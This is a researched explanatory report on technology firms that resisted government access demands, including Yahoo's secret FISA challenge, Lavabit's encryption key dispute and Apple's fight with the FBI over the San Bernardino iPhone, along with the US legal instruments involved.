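# Technology firms that refused their own governments' access demands, from Apple and the FBI to Anthropic and the Pentagon

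## What governments can demand and how a company can refuse

An access demand is a government's demand that a company hand over data, help open a product, or let officials use a product on the government's terms. Large technology companies routinely receive such demands and comply with most. A few have openly refused a demand from their home state, the country whose law governs the company itself. Apple refused to write software to help the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) open a dead gunman's iPhone. Microsoft fought a US warrant for emails it stored in Ireland. In 2026 the AI developer Anthropic went to court against the US Department of War (the Pentagon) in a dispute over how the military could use its models. A home state is harder to refuse than a foreign one because a company can leave a foreign market, but its headquarters and most of its senior staff remain subject to its home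 country's courts.

### Four kinds of demand

The most ordinary demand is for data the company already holds. For example, police investigating a fraud want one suspect's emails, and the provider copies them from that person's account.

A demand for a key or secret reaches much further. An email service may protect all its customers' traffic with a single encryption key, so anyone with the key can read everyone's mail, even if investigators want only one person's. In 2013, the FBI sought such a key from Lavabit, a small encrypted email service.

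Officials may also want the company's engineers to build something new. After the December 2015 attack in San Bernardino, California, the FBI had an attacker's locked iPhone, which Apple could not read. The phone would erase itself after ten wrong guesses at its four-digit passcode. According to EPIC's *Apple v. FBI*, a case file kept by a privacy group that filed a brief supporting Apple, a court ordered Apple to supply software that would switch off the auto-erase function, let the FBI enter passcodes electronically, and remove the added delay between guesses. With that software, a computer could try all 10,000 possible passcodes.

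The last kind of demand is to use a product without the maker's restrictions. The Pentagon's "all lawful uses" term, for example, is a contract clause that lets it use an AI model for anything the law allows, even if the maker's own rules forbid it. This kind of demand requires the maker to give up its say over what the product does, but not to hand over a customer's data or break any security.

### The American legal instruments

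Most of the companies in these disputes are American, and the main American law on stored data is the Stored Communications Act of 1986. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, but courts have generally held that it does not protect information a person has shared with a third party, and every email passes through a provider. Congress wrote the Act to fill that gap, as the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of Governmental Action Under the Stored Communications Act (SCA)* (2022) explains.

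The subpoena is the weakest instrument. An agency can issue one under its own statutory powers, and prosecutors can obtain one through a grand jury or a trial. No judge has to approve it beforehand, and the material need only be relevant to the investigation. The U.S. Code's *Required disclosure of customer communications or records* lets the government use a subpoena to get a customer's name and address, session times, network address, and the card or bank account used to pay for the service.

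Officials need a court order for fuller records. A judge may grant it only if they offer "specific and articulable facts" that give reasonable grounds to think the records are relevant and material to an ongoing criminal investigation. The contents of messages generally require a warrant, which a judge issues on probable cause. This is a stricter standard, under which officials must show good reason to expect evidence of a crime. The Act lets officials obtain some older messages with less than a warrant if they notify the customer, but a federal appeals court has held that the Constitution requires a warrant for the contents of email. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court also required a warrant for a mobile phone's location history, which the government had obtained with only a court order.

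None of these three instruments automatically requires the provider to keep the demand secret. For that, officials must ask a judge for a gag order, which bars the provider from telling the customer or the public about the demand. Under the U.S. Code, the judge must grant it if there is reason to believe that disclosure would endanger someone, prompt a suspect to flee, lead to the destruction of evidence or the intimidation of witnesses, or otherwise seriously jeopardise the investigation. The last ground is broad, and the judge decides how long the order lasts.

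The FBI can send a national security letter without a judge's approval, but the letter covers only limited customer records, less than a warrant can reach. Senior headquarters officials and the heads of field offices issue these letters, and the records must be relevant to an investigation of international terrorism or foreign spying. The FBI usually imposes secrecy by certifying that disclosure may harm national security, an investigation, diplomatic relations or someone's safety, though the recipient may still consult a lawyer. The Congressional Research Service's *National Security Letters in Foreign Intelligence Investigations* reports that use of the letters grew from 8,500 requests in 2000 to 47,000 in 2005, after Congress loosened the rules in 2001. The Justice Department's inspector general found that the FBI had broken the governing statutes and its own policies as use grew. Since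 2015, a recipient who objects to the secrecy requirement can make the government justify it in court.

Foreign intelligence directives go further. Under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, the attorney general and the director of national intelligence could order a provider to supply what the U.S. Code calls "all information, facilities, or assistance necessary" to collect the communications of foreigners abroad. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which meets in secret, approves the collection procedures for up to a year at a time. It does not rule on each target, and officials need not show probable cause. The provider must help in a way that keeps the collection secret.

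Section 702 lapsed on June 12, 2026, but *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) explains that existing directives bind providers until they expire and that the court can still punish disobedience. Collection can continue until March 17, 2027, and some senior Democrats want to renew the law before the new Congress sits, as Sledge reported in November in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (2026).

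An order under the All Writs Act is the most open-ended of the six. The 1789 Act lets a federal court issue any order "necessary or appropriate" to support its jurisdiction, so long as the order fits the established principles of law. The Lowell Milken Institute's *All Writs Act Handout* (2016) reproduces the two-sentence text. In practice, officials first get a warrant to search a device, then ask the court to make the manufacturer help. The Act has no secrecy clause and no list of what a company may have to do. The limits come from a test the Supreme Court set in 1977, which Apple and the FBI later fought over.

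### Pressure through contracts

A government can also press a company as a customer, without ordering it to do anything. It can make a contract conditional on the "all lawful uses" term, cancel work already under way, or designate the company a supply chain risk, which excludes it from certain government systems on national security grounds.

A company can legally refuse a contract term. But the protections described above don't apply, since officials need no probable cause to buy from someone else and the company has no order to challenge. If it thinks the government is punishing it for refusing, it has to sue and persuade a judge to intervene, often after it has lost the business. The Defense Production Act of 1950 makes the distinction between a contract offer and a legal demand less clear, because it lets the president require companies to give priority to orders needed for national defence.

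### Ways to refuse

Companies usually negotiate first. A provider's lawyers can ask for fewer accounts or a shorter span of dates, and officials in a hurry may agree. Michigan Public's *Apple Vs. The FBI*, a report from the weeks after the San Bernardino dispute, noted that the two sides had for years settled such requests behind closed doors. Settling privately takes little effort from either side. It also sets no precedent, and outsiders cannot tell a company that bargains hard from one that gives in.

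If talks fail, the company can file a motion to quash, which asks a judge to cancel or narrow the demand. The grounds depend on the type of demand. A provider can challenge a court order for records as unusually voluminous or unduly burdensome. The U.S. Code lets it challenge a national security letter on the grounds that compliance would be "unreasonable, oppressive, or otherwise unlawful". Since 2018, a provider has also had 14 days to object that handing over a foreigner's messages risks breaking foreign law, but only if the customer lives outside the United States and the other country has a data agreement with the U.S. government. The provider must preserve the messages while the judge decides, but normally doesn't have to hand them over.

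Providers have both lost and won such challenges to foreign intelligence directives in secret proceedings. In 2014 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court ordered a provider that had refused Section 702 directives to comply. When the opinion came out, the ACLU, a civil liberties group, said it was the first public sign that any company had refused one. In 2022 the court agreed with another company that it was not an "electronic communication service provider" for some of what a directive covered, and modified the directive. An appeals panel upheld the ruling in 2023 and remarked that Congress could update the law, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, a database of court cases. Congress widened the definition the following year. The public version of the court's *2022 FISC ECSP Opinion* (2023) conceals the company's name, so the company could not take credit with its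 customers. There may well be other refusals of this kind that are not publicly known.

Some companies refuse in advance through the design of their products. In 2014, Apple and Google began to encrypt phones by default without keeping a key that could unlock them. Finklea, Thompson and Jaikaran (2016) pointed out in *Court-Ordered Access to Smart Phones* that such companies cannot easily unlock a device even when officials bring a valid order. This approach works better against demands for existing data than against demands for new engineering. In the San Bernardino case, the FBI asked Apple for custom software because Apple had nothing to hand over.

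A company can also withdraw the product, as Lavabit did when it shut down its whole service in 2013. Withdrawal ends the dispute over future customers, but the people the company meant to protect lose the service, and the company is still subject to any order it has already received.

Finally, a company can go public, unless a gag order forbids it. Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, published a letter to customers calling the FBI's order a "dangerous precedent". He could do so partly because the FBI had asked the court to unseal the case and had told the press about it.

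### From an order to an appeal

An American company usually has to disobey an order for evidence before a higher court will rule on it. The steps are roughly as follows.

1. The order arrives and a deadline starts. Apple had five business days to tell the court that the San Bernardino order was unreasonably burdensome.
2. The company's lawyers check that the order is valid and try to negotiate its scope.
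3. If that fails, the company asks the court to quash or modify the order.
4. If the judge says no, the company must choose between obeying and refusing. In most cases it cannot appeal yet.
5. If it refuses, the government asks the judge to find it in civil contempt. This is a finding that a party has disobeyed an order, and the penalties, often a daily fine, last until it obeys.
6. The company appeals against the contempt finding and argues there that the original order was unlawful. If it loses, it must comply, and it may owe the fines as well.

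The fourth step seems perverse because a company must refuse and risk contempt before it can appeal. Ryan objected to this in *United States v. Ryan* (1971), after a grand jury demanded that he produce the records of five companies doing business in Kenya. He argued that without an immediate appeal, he would have to do all the work of complying before a higher court could decide whether he had to. Justice Brennan, writing for a unanimous Supreme Court, answered that Ryan could instead refuse and raise his objections if the government sought to hold him in contempt. Brennan reasoned that criminal investigations would stall if everyone who received a subpoena could appeal immediately.

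Brennan allowed exceptions. One covers an owner whose papers are held by someone else, because a mere custodian would be unlikely to risk contempt for the owner's sake. Some technology companies have since risked contempt for their customers.

Challenges to foreign intelligence directives go to the surveillance court instead, which must reject a frivolous challenge within five days and decide a serious one within 30, though it can extend those limits. The losing side can appeal to a special court of review and then ask the Supreme Court to hear the case. Neither step requires a contempt finding. The company files everything under seal, and the directive stays in force unless a judge changes or cancels it.

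### What refusal can cost

Legal exposure is what a company risks under the law by refusing a demand: contempt fines, an order to comply, and the expense of the lawsuit. Court records and penalties actually paid are the best evidence of it, and threats in government briefs are weaker evidence. A provider that complies with valid legal process is immune from lawsuits over it, and the government generally reimburses its costs. But a provider that knowingly gives away customers' data without such process owes each successful claimant at least $1,000, and possibly punitive damages. Companies therefore have a reason to check that an order is valid before they comply.

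Political backlash includes actions that officials and organised groups take against the company beyond the original demand. Examples are hostile bills, investigations, cancelled contracts and court briefs like those that police associations and some victims' families filed against Apple in 2016. The evidence that an action is backlash is strong when an official with power over the company gives the refusal as the reason, and weaker when the only link is timing. A formal exclusion from government work can count as both a legal consequence and political backlash, since it has legal force and an official chose to impose it.

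Customer trust is whether people and businesses keep relying on the company, and a refusal may increase it. The relevant evidence is customers' behaviour, such as accounts opened or closed soon after the news, or contracts signed or dropped by customers who cite the dispute as the reason. Executives' sworn statements about lost deals are useful, but a company asking a judge for relief has an interest in making the damage look large.

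A share price alone is weak evidence of any of this. It moves with earnings and the whole market, and even after a sharp fall on the relevant day, investors could have feared a fine, an angry president or the loss of customers. Opinion polls are weak evidence for different reasons. Most respondents may not be customers, answers depend heavily on the wording of the question, and people who say they disapprove of a company often keep using its products.

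## Yahoo, Lavabit and the Snowden disclosures, 2007 to 2014

Customers can reward a company for refusing an access demand only if they hear about it. When Yahoo refused to help with foreign intelligence surveillance in 2007, almost nobody knew outside the government, the court and a few people at the company with security clearances. That changed after June 2013, when Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), gave journalists many of the agency's secret documents.

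### Yahoo's secret challenge

The directives came under the Protect America Act of 2007, the forerunner of Section 702. The Act covered anyone officials reasonably believed to be outside the United States. Matthew Olsen, a Justice Department official who worked on the case, described Yahoo's response in his sworn *Declaration of Matthew G. Olsen* (2008). Officials understood from early talks that Yahoo would not comply without a court order. The government served its directives on November 8, 2007, and Yahoo refused by letter the same day.

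The letter gave four reasons. The surveillance could cover Americans without a warrant if they were abroad or wrote to someone abroad. The surveillance court would review only part of the government's paperwork, under a lenient standard, and perhaps months after the monitoring began. Officials had to certify only that foreign intelligence was "a significant purpose" of the collection, but Yahoo thought the Constitution might require it to be the main purpose. Finally, Yahoo could be held liable, because the Act's immunity for providers was due to expire in February 2008 but a directive could run for up to a year. Telephone companies already faced lawsuits over other warrantless surveillance. A court order would carry its own immunity, so Yahoo had both a business and a constitutional reason to insist on one.

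On November 21, the government asked the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court to compel Yahoo to comply. In a January 2008 brief, its lawyers argued that Yahoo could not rely on its customers' Fourth Amendment rights because those rights are personal. The brief, which the Department of Justice released with *The United States' Response to the Court's March 14, 2016 Order* (2016), cited a Supreme Court decision against a bank that had tried to assert its depositors' rights. The lawyers added that a customer could object personally if prosecutors ever used the material in a criminal case, an option unavailable to anyone the government watched but never prosecuted.

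The court agreed with Yahoo on that point but ruled against it on the rest. In a 98-page opinion on April 25, 2008, it held that the directives were lawful and told Yahoo to comply "forthwith". Yahoo's outside lawyer, Marc Zwillinger, first read a redacted copy at the Justice Department four days later. Officials did not let him take notes on page 70, which covered the kinds of help Yahoo would have to give. Yahoo first saw the opinion on May 5, and the department wanted a written answer by that evening.

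Yahoo petitioned for an appeal the same day, and on May 6 it asked the court to suspend the order during the appeal. An earlier appeal ruling had listed six safeguards that made foreign intelligence surveillance reasonable. Yahoo's lawyers argued that Congress had since dropped three of them: a judge's prior approval, probable cause to think a foreign agent was using the particular account, and a finding that ordinary investigation would not produce the information. They also argued that the harm would be permanent because nobody could make officials forget emails they had read.

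### The doubling fine

The department replied on May 9 with the *Government's Motion for an Order of Civil Contempt* (2008). If the court refused to suspend its order and Yahoo had not begun to comply within 24 hours, government lawyers wanted the company fined at least $250,000 for each further day. The fine would double every week. These terms became public in 2014.

At the minimum rate, the first week costs 7 × $250,000, or $1.75 million, and each later week costs twice as much as the week before. The total after *n* weeks is therefore $1.75 million × (2^n − 1).

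| Week | Daily fine during that week | Total by the end of it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $250,000 | $1.75 million |
| 4 | $2 million | $26 million |
| 8 | $32 million | $446 million |
| 10 | $128 million | $1.8 billion |
| 12 | $512 million | $7.2 billion |

The NZ Herald pointed out that the twelve-week total equals Yahoo's entire revenue for 2008. Yahoo could have afforded a flat fine of $250,000 a day, which comes to about $91 million a year, or a little over 1% of that revenue. Because the fine doubled, the company had perhaps two months before it threatened its survival, and the appeal took more than three.

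Yahoo never paid any of the penalties. On May 9, Judge Reggie Walton refused to suspend the order, and the company began to comply on May 12, the day the ruling reached its lawyer. In its compliance report, Yahoo (2008) told the court that it had started with the government's priority accounts and, by May 14, had begun surveillance on every account on the full list that it could match to its system. The Justice Department later defended the motion, saying it had sought penalties only after Yahoo had lost in court and still refused to obey. That is accurate, although by then Yahoo was asking only for a delay while it appealed.

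The appeals court ruled on August 22, 2008. According to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (2014), the judges agreed that Yahoo could assert its customers' rights but held that this kind of foreign intelligence collection needed no traditional warrant and was reasonable given the safeguards in place. Nobody took the case to the Supreme Court. As emptywheel's *Yahoo's Lawyer's Take on the Yahoo Trove* explains, Congress wrote providers' right to bring such challenges into the 2008 law that created Section 702. Companies that later fought Section 702 directives therefore did not have to establish that right again.

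Yahoo had also litigated without seeing much of the evidence. Techdirt's *More Yahoo vs. The NSA* quotes Yahoo's lawyers, who said that the government's secret filings included a January 2008 decision on the surveillance procedures. The lawyers could not use that decision to show how targeting mistakes might affect people. They also could not test the government's assurance that it kept no database of information collected incidentally from Americans.

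In May 2008 the court allowed the government to show other providers the ruling against Yahoo, with the company's name removed. The ABA Journal's *US threatened $250K daily fine to get Yahoo to turn over* reports that officials used documents from the case to persuade other technology companies to hand over customer information. Yahoo's customers did not learn of the challenge at the time.

The court of review published its opinion in January 2009 without naming Yahoo. Yahoo's lawyers wrote in ZwillGen's *Highlights from the Newly Declassified FISCR Documents* (2014) that officials had originally told them to wait 25 years before talking about the case. After the Snowden leaks, Yahoo asked the court on June 14, 2013, to publish the record, and the government soon agreed to let the company identify itself. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *In re Directives to Yahoo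 Pursuant to Section 105B*, Yahoo released more than 1,500 pages in September 2014 and a further set in May 2016, almost nine years after it first refused.

### Qwest's disputed claim of retaliation

Qwest, an American telephone company, may have lost government business because it secretly refused an NSA request. Its former chief executive, Joseph Nacchio, made this claim in court papers unsealed in October 2007, a month before Yahoo's refusal. According to ABC News's *Ex-Qwest CEO* (2007), he said that the NSA asked for customers' calling records at a meeting on February 27, 2001, and that after Qwest declined, the NSA and other agencies denied it contracts. The Los Angeles Times' *Pre-9/11 wiretap bid is alleged* valued one lost contract at $200 million and reported Nacchio's statement that Qwest's top lawyer had considered the NSA programme illegal.

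Nacchio had a strong motive to say this. A jury had convicted him that April on 19 counts of insider trading, and he was appealing. If he had expected large secret contracts in early 2001, his confidence in the company's earnings would look less like deception. The trial judge ruled the classified evidence irrelevant, so the jury never considered it, according to 5280's *Oral Argument Today in Joseph Nacchio Appeal*. In the separate civil fraud case, the director of national intelligence tried to keep the contract information out of court as a state secret, according to Fierce Network's *Feds fight Nacchio info request*.

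Henson (2007), in *Govt. Account Contradicts Nacchio's NSA Allegations*, reported that the government disputed the link between the refusal and the lost contracts in newly unsealed documents. In *Update on the Government's Response to Nacchio* (2007), the national security blog emptywheel reviewed the available filings and found no dispute that the NSA had asked for something Qwest's lawyer thought illegal. It remained unclear whether Qwest lost the work because it refused. Companies lose federal contracts for many reasons, and without the procurement files or an official who would confirm the motive, Nacchio had little evidence beyond the timing.

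### Lavabit's key

Lavabit's dispute with the FBI began in June 2013, the month of the first Snowden stories. Ladar Levison owned and ran the company alone. The government was investigating one user and obtained an order to record details of that person's communications, such as whom they wrote to and when. It then obtained a warrant for the private encryption key needed to read the recorded traffic.

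That key protected the connection between Lavabit and its customers. At the time, a customer's device typically encrypted a temporary secret with the provider's public key, which anyone could see, and only the provider's matching private key could recover it. The device and the provider then used the secret to encrypt everything they sent during that session, including the customer's password. Lavabit used the same private key for all its customers, so handing it over exposed every one of them. The EFF, a digital rights group that supported Lavabit in court, put the number of customers at 400,000. Even if investigators had promised to look only at the suspect's messages, they would still have been able to decrypt other customers' connections.

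According to Midpage's *United States v. Lavabit LLC*, a machine-written case summary, Levison offered to collect the suspect's data himself for a fee. The government wanted the key instead. On August 1, 2013, Judge Claude Hilton refused to quash the demand or unseal the case and gave Levison until the next day to comply. Courthouse News reported that Levison handed over the key on paper in 4-point type. To use it, investigators would have had to copy it out without error. Hilton then fined Levison $5,000 a day from August 5 until he supplied a usable copy.

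Levison gave the government a disk with the keys on August 7, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *United States v. Lavabit*, and immediately closed the service. Two days of fines would have come to only $10,000, far less than the loss of his business. He closed it because he could no longer promise customers that their mail was private.

Levison's appeal failed in April 2014 for a procedural reason. Appeals courts generally consider only objections that the losing side raised before the trial judge, and the Fourth Circuit found that Lavabit had not properly raised its main arguments there. The judges upheld the contempt finding without deciding whether the government can compel a provider to surrender a master key, as Just Security explained in *Fourth Circuit Upholds Contempt Against Lavabit, Doesn't Decide Gov't Access to Encryption*. Yahoo, which had an experienced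 law firm, also lost its case, but it got a full ruling on its objections, whereas Lavabit lost its business without getting one.

### What changed after Snowden

The leaked papers described Prism, an NSA programme for collecting communications through American internet companies. It targeted foreigners abroad, so foreign customers had the most reason to look for another provider. Companies that had quietly cooperated now risked losing customers, as did Yahoo, which had fought the government's demands in secret and could not yet prove it.

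ITIF (2013), a technology policy think tank, estimated that American cloud computing firms could lose $22 billion to $35 billion in sales by 2016. Out-Law's *US cloud providers set to lose billions following Prism revelations* noted ITIF's admission that the extent of the damage was still unclear. James Staten, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, thought the estimate was too low because it counted only the reactions of foreign companies. In *The Cost of PRISM Will Be Larger Than ITIF Projects*, he put the possible loss at up to $180 billion, a quarter of the revenue of all IT service providers, if customers cared more about spying than about the benefits of the cloud.

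Forrester later found that fewer than a third of companies outside the United States had moved data away from American partners. In *PRISM's Business Impact*, it cut its estimate to $47 billion in potential revenue over three years, about a quarter of Staten's upper figure. That is still higher than ITIF's worst case, but the two are not directly comparable because Forrester's figure covers outsourcing as well as cloud services. It is also an estimate of sales that never happened, so nobody can check it against company accounts. The evidence suggests that American suppliers lost foreign business, but not that customers left en masse. Because the figures cover these suppliers as a group, they do not show whether companies that resisted the government kept more customers than those that did not.

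Even a moderate loss gave companies a reason to show that they were resisting. Yahoo sued in September 2013 for the right to publish how many foreign intelligence demands it received, JURIST reported in *Yahoo files suit to disclose details of data requests from government*. Several companies settled with the government over such figures in January 2014. Publicity alone could not reassure customers whose messages the provider could still read, because the government could return with another order.

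Encryption offered more durable protection. The government could compel Yahoo to hand over messages and Lavabit to hand over a key because Yahoo could read the messages and Lavabit held the key. If only the customer holds the key, the provider cannot turn over the contents, however much a judge fines it. Companies could also limit the damage from losing a key like Lavabit's by using forward secrecy, in which each connection uses a temporary key that both sides then discard. Someone who later seizes the main key cannot decrypt traffic recorded earlier, though they may still be able to impersonate the service.

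Apple and Google began encrypting phones by default in 2014. This mattered because most people never change a security setting, and because customers no longer had to judge a company's promises about future demands. Email was harder to protect this way because a provider normally needs to read messages to search them or filter spam on its own servers, and a court can order it to produce anything it can read.

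## Apple and the FBI, 2015 to 2020

On December 2, 2015, Syed Rizwan Farook and his wife, Tashfeen Malik, shot dead 14 people and injured 22 in San Bernardino, California. Both died in a shoot-out with police later that day. The next day, FBI agents searched a car under a warrant and found Farook's work phone, a locked iPhone 5C. It belonged to his employer, the county health department, which consented to a search. Apple disputed whether a court could make the company do the work of opening the phone, but it never disputed the FBI's right to read what was on it.

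### The reset password

The FBI already had some of the phone's contents from iCloud, Apple's online storage service. iPhones can send backups to iCloud, and at the time Apple could read them and hand them over under a warrant. The latest backup of Farook's phone dated from October 19, about six weeks before the attack, according to the Justice Department's *Government's Ex Parte Application for Order Compelling Apple Inc. to Assist Agents* (2016). Earlier backups had been almost weekly. Christopher Pluhar, an FBI forensic examiner, told the court that Farook might have switched them off. Telephone records showed that Farook had used the phone to contact Malik between July and November, but the backups contained no trace of these contacts.

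Pluhar had also examined two of Farook's other mobile devices, which someone had wrecked and thrown into a dumpster behind his home. If Farook destroyed those and left his work phone intact, the work phone may have held little that he wanted to hide, but the FBI could not know without opening it.

A fresh backup might have avoided the dispute. A locked iPhone can back itself up if it has power and a Wi-Fi network it recognises. But on December 6, county staff reset Farook's iCloud password at the FBI's request, and the phone, which still had the old password, could no longer log in. Apple told reporters that the reset had probably eliminated the chance of getting the data without new software, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *FBI v. Apple timeline*. FBI director James Comey conceded to Congress in March that the reset was a mistake. The reset may have made no difference, because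 the phone would not have sent a backup if backups were switched off.

### Thirteen minutes to guess a passcode

The government applied for an order under the All Writs Act on February 16, 2016. Magistrate Judge Sheri Pym signed it the same day without hearing from Apple.

Farook's phone encrypted its files using his passcode and a 256-bit number that Apple had fused into the phone during manufacture. The FBI had no practical way to extract that number, so it had to make every passcode guess on the phone itself instead of copying the files to a fast computer and guessing there.

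Apple's software made guessing the passcode slow and risky. Pluhar suspected that the auto-erase function was on, because the county had issued the phone with it on and the last backup showed the same setting. The phone imposed a wait of one minute after the fifth wrong guess, five minutes after the sixth, 15 minutes after the seventh and again after the eighth, and an hour after the ninth. Ten guesses would therefore take more than an hour and a half, and someone had to type each one on the screen.

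The U.S. District Court for the Central District of California's *Order Compelling Apple, Inc. to Assist Agents in Search* (2016) required Apple to supply software that removed all three obstacles. The only remaining delay would be the time the phone needed to process each guess. Apple's published security guide put that at about 80 milliseconds, so trying all 10,000 four-digit codes would take about 800 seconds.

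| Type of passcode | Possible codes | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| Four digits | 10,000 | 13 minutes |
| Six digits | 1,000,000 | 22 hours |
| Six lower-case letters or digits | 2.2 billion | 5.5 years |

On average, finding the right code would require trying half of the possible codes. The same software would have been nearly useless against a long passcode with letters in it, but most people use a few digits.

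The FBI could not write this software alone, because an iPhone runs only software that Apple has digitally signed with a secret key.

Pym's order called for Apple to code the software so that it would run only on Farook's phone and only in temporary memory. Apple could also keep the phone on its own premises while the FBI sent passcode guesses remotely. These limits made the software less likely to leak, but they did not stop other prosecutors from asking for the same thing.

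### The New York Telephone test

The central precedent in the legal argument was *United States v. New York Telephone* (1977). The FBI was investigating an illegal gambling operation and had a court's permission to use a pen register, a device that records the numbers someone dials. The telephone company told agents how to install one but would not lease them the line they needed to do it discreetly. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that a judge could use the All Writs Act to make the company help.

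From that ruling, later judges took three factors to weigh before ordering an outsider to assist:

- how close the company is to the crime or the investigation
- how heavy a burden the order would place on it
- whether the government really needs its help

The government's lawyers argued that Apple was closely connected to the case because it had designed and sold the phone and still owned the operating system, which it only licensed to users and which was now blocking a lawful search. Apple's lawyers replied that the company had sold the phone and had no more to do with the crime than a carmaker has with a fraudster who drives to work. The 1977 case helps Apple here, because the gamblers were using the telephone company's own lines and that company was a regulated utility with a duty to serve the public.

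The parties disagreed most about burden. The Justice Department argued that writing code was not an unreasonable burden for a company that does so routinely, especially if the government paid. Apple estimated that the job would take up a substantial part of six to ten engineers' time for two to four weeks, according to MacRumors' *Apple Files Official Motion to Vacate Court Order* (2016). That is at most 40 engineer-weeks, which is very little work for a company with about 110,000 employees. Apple argued more convincingly that it would need a permanent team to handle repeat requests and that the tool would endanger the security its customers were paying for.

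The government told the court that Apple's help was necessary because nobody else could get past these features. Apple answered that the FBI had not shown that it had asked other federal agencies for help, and that the FBI had itself ruined the chance of getting the data through a backup.

In a March brief, the government's lawyers suggested that Apple could, if it preferred, hand over its source code and signing key and let the FBI write the software, which would have required less of Apple's labour. They cited the contempt ruling against Lavabit in support. Handing over the key would have reached much further than Pym's order, because anyone with it could sign software for any iPhone.

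### Compelled speech and the next phone

Apple also argued that the order was unconstitutional. Courts had held that computer code can be speech under the First Amendment, and Apple said that an order to write code it objected to was compelled speech, according to Connecticut Public (2016). Fortune (2016) reported that Apple also claimed a violation of its Fifth Amendment right to due process. The government responded to the speech argument by saying that the order concerned what the software did and that nobody would take the software as a statement of Apple's opinions. No court ruled on the speech argument, but a judge who accepted it in full would have had trouble explaining why the state may require, for example, safety software in cars.

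Apple's warning about precedent had more evidence behind it. Comey said the FBI was not trying to set one. But Manhattan's district attorney, Cyrus Vance, had 155 to 160 devices he wanted to open, and officials in Sacramento had more than 100, according to the introduction to Apple's motion, reproduced in BrokeAndBroker's *READ FULL-TEXT Apple Inc Motion To Vacate* (2016). These phones did not have to be connected to terrorism. Apple's lawyers also asked what would stop a court from ordering code that switched on a phone's microphone or camera.

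Comey was right in a narrow sense, because one magistrate judge's order does not bind another judge. But prosecutors with other locked phones would have cited the order, and Apple's argument that compliance was too burdensome would have been weaker in later cases because the company would already have built the tool.

### The Brooklyn ruling

A judge in New York had been considering a similar application since October 2015. Drug enforcement agents there had seized an iPhone 5s from Jun Feng, a suspected methamphetamine dealer. The phone ran an older operating system, iOS 7, so Apple could extract its data without writing new software. Apple had done this for the government at least 70 times, and in Feng's case it supplied the technical wording for the order.

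Magistrate Judge James Orenstein would not sign the order without hearing from Apple. Apple at first discussed only whether the work was feasible and how much trouble it would be, so Orenstein had to ask it to address whether the All Writs Act allowed the order. His scepticism did much to change Apple's policy, and by February the company was objecting to every such order it received, across nine further requests covering 12 devices.

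Orenstein (2016), in *Memorandum and Order*, ruled against the government on February 29, 13 days after Pym signed her order. About a third of his 50-page opinion concerns a phrase in the Act that limits courts to orders "agreeable to the usages and principles of law". The government read this as permission for anything Congress had not prohibited. Orenstein tested that reading with a hypothetical in which the president asks Congress for the power to compel Apple's help and every member votes no. On the government's theory, a judge could still grant the power the next day, because rejecting a bill does not prohibit what it proposed.

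In 1994 Congress required telephone carriers to keep their networks open to wiretaps but exempted "information services", a category that Judge James Orenstein thought covered Apple. Officials later discussed extending the law, but on the day the government filed its Brooklyn application, FBI director James Comey told the Senate that the administration was not seeking legislation at that time. Orenstein concluded that the government was asking a court for a power that Congress had chosen not to grant.

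This is a powerful argument, but it treats Congress's silence as a decision, and legislators fail to act for many reasons. Three bills in 2015 would have barred the government from forcing companies to give this kind of help, and those had not become law either. Orenstein himself called it a close call whether the 1994 law and related statutes amounted to an actual prohibition.

He also found for Apple on all three factors. Feng owned his phone, so Apple was not close to the crime. The burden included staff time, damage to Apple's reputation, and limits on its freedom to decide what kind of company it wanted to be. To test how far the government's theory went, he asked whether a court could make a drug company that objected to executions supply drugs for lethal injections. The government's lawyers never gave him a direct answer.

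Judge Orenstein noticed that the government had contradicted itself about whether it needed Apple's help. It told him that it could not get past Feng's passcode without Apple. Three months earlier, in another Brooklyn case, it had told a different judge that Homeland Security had technology to unlock an iPhone running newer software. Asked to explain, government lawyers said that success depended on the device and that the tool might destroy Feng's data. Orenstein held that the government had failed to prove it needed Apple.

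His decision did not bind Pym, but if a court could not order Apple to do a routine extraction, an order to write new software would be hard to justify.

### What the refusal cost Apple

Apple's legal exposure was slight. It paid no fine, and Pym never held it in contempt. On February 19 the government asked her to compel Apple to comply, although Apple still had several days to object. The government conceded in a footnote that the motion was "not legally necessary", but the filing let the Justice Department publicly accuse Apple of protecting its "marketing strategy".

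Donald Trump, then a candidate for the Republican nomination, called for a boycott of Apple until it gave the FBI what it wanted. Senator Tom Cotton accused the company of putting a dead terrorist's privacy above Americans' safety. Most of the Republican candidates expressed at least some support for the court's order, according to The Christian Science Monitor. President Obama, without naming Apple, told an audience in Texas that an absolute position on encryption amounted to "fetishizing our phones above every other value". Some victims' families backed the government in court, but Salihin Kondoker, whose wife had survived the shooting, wrote to the judge in support of Apple.

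EPIC lists a joint brief supporting Apple from 15 companies, including Amazon, Facebook, Google and Microsoft, some of them Apple's direct competitors. They shared Apple's interest in the outcome because any of them could have been the next company ordered to write software for the FBI.

Opinion polls gave opposite results. In a Pew Research Center poll in late February, 51% of Americans thought Apple should unlock the phone and 38% thought it should not. Pew had presented the choice as one between helping the FBI's investigation and protecting other users' information. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll the same month, 46% agreed with Apple's decision to oppose the order and 35% did not. Reuters and Ipsos had first explained Apple's fear that it would have to help in later cases unrelated to national security and that hackers might benefit.

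Mentioning future cases seems to have changed many people's answers. The word "unlock" may also have misled some of Pew's respondents, because it suggests that Apple had a key and was refusing to use it. Pew found iPhone owners nearly evenly split, with 47% for unlocking and 43% against. Their views matter more for customer trust, though they had already bought the phone.

Apple's sales show no sign that the dispute hurt the company. Apple sold 51.2 million iPhones between January and March 2016, 16% fewer than a year earlier and the iPhone's first year-over-year decline. But its revenue for the quarter, $50.6 billion, was within the $50 billion to $53 billion it had forecast on January 26, three weeks before Pym's order. The slump was already under way, and if Apple lost or gained any customers because of the dispute, the effect was too small to see.

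### Two cases without a ruling

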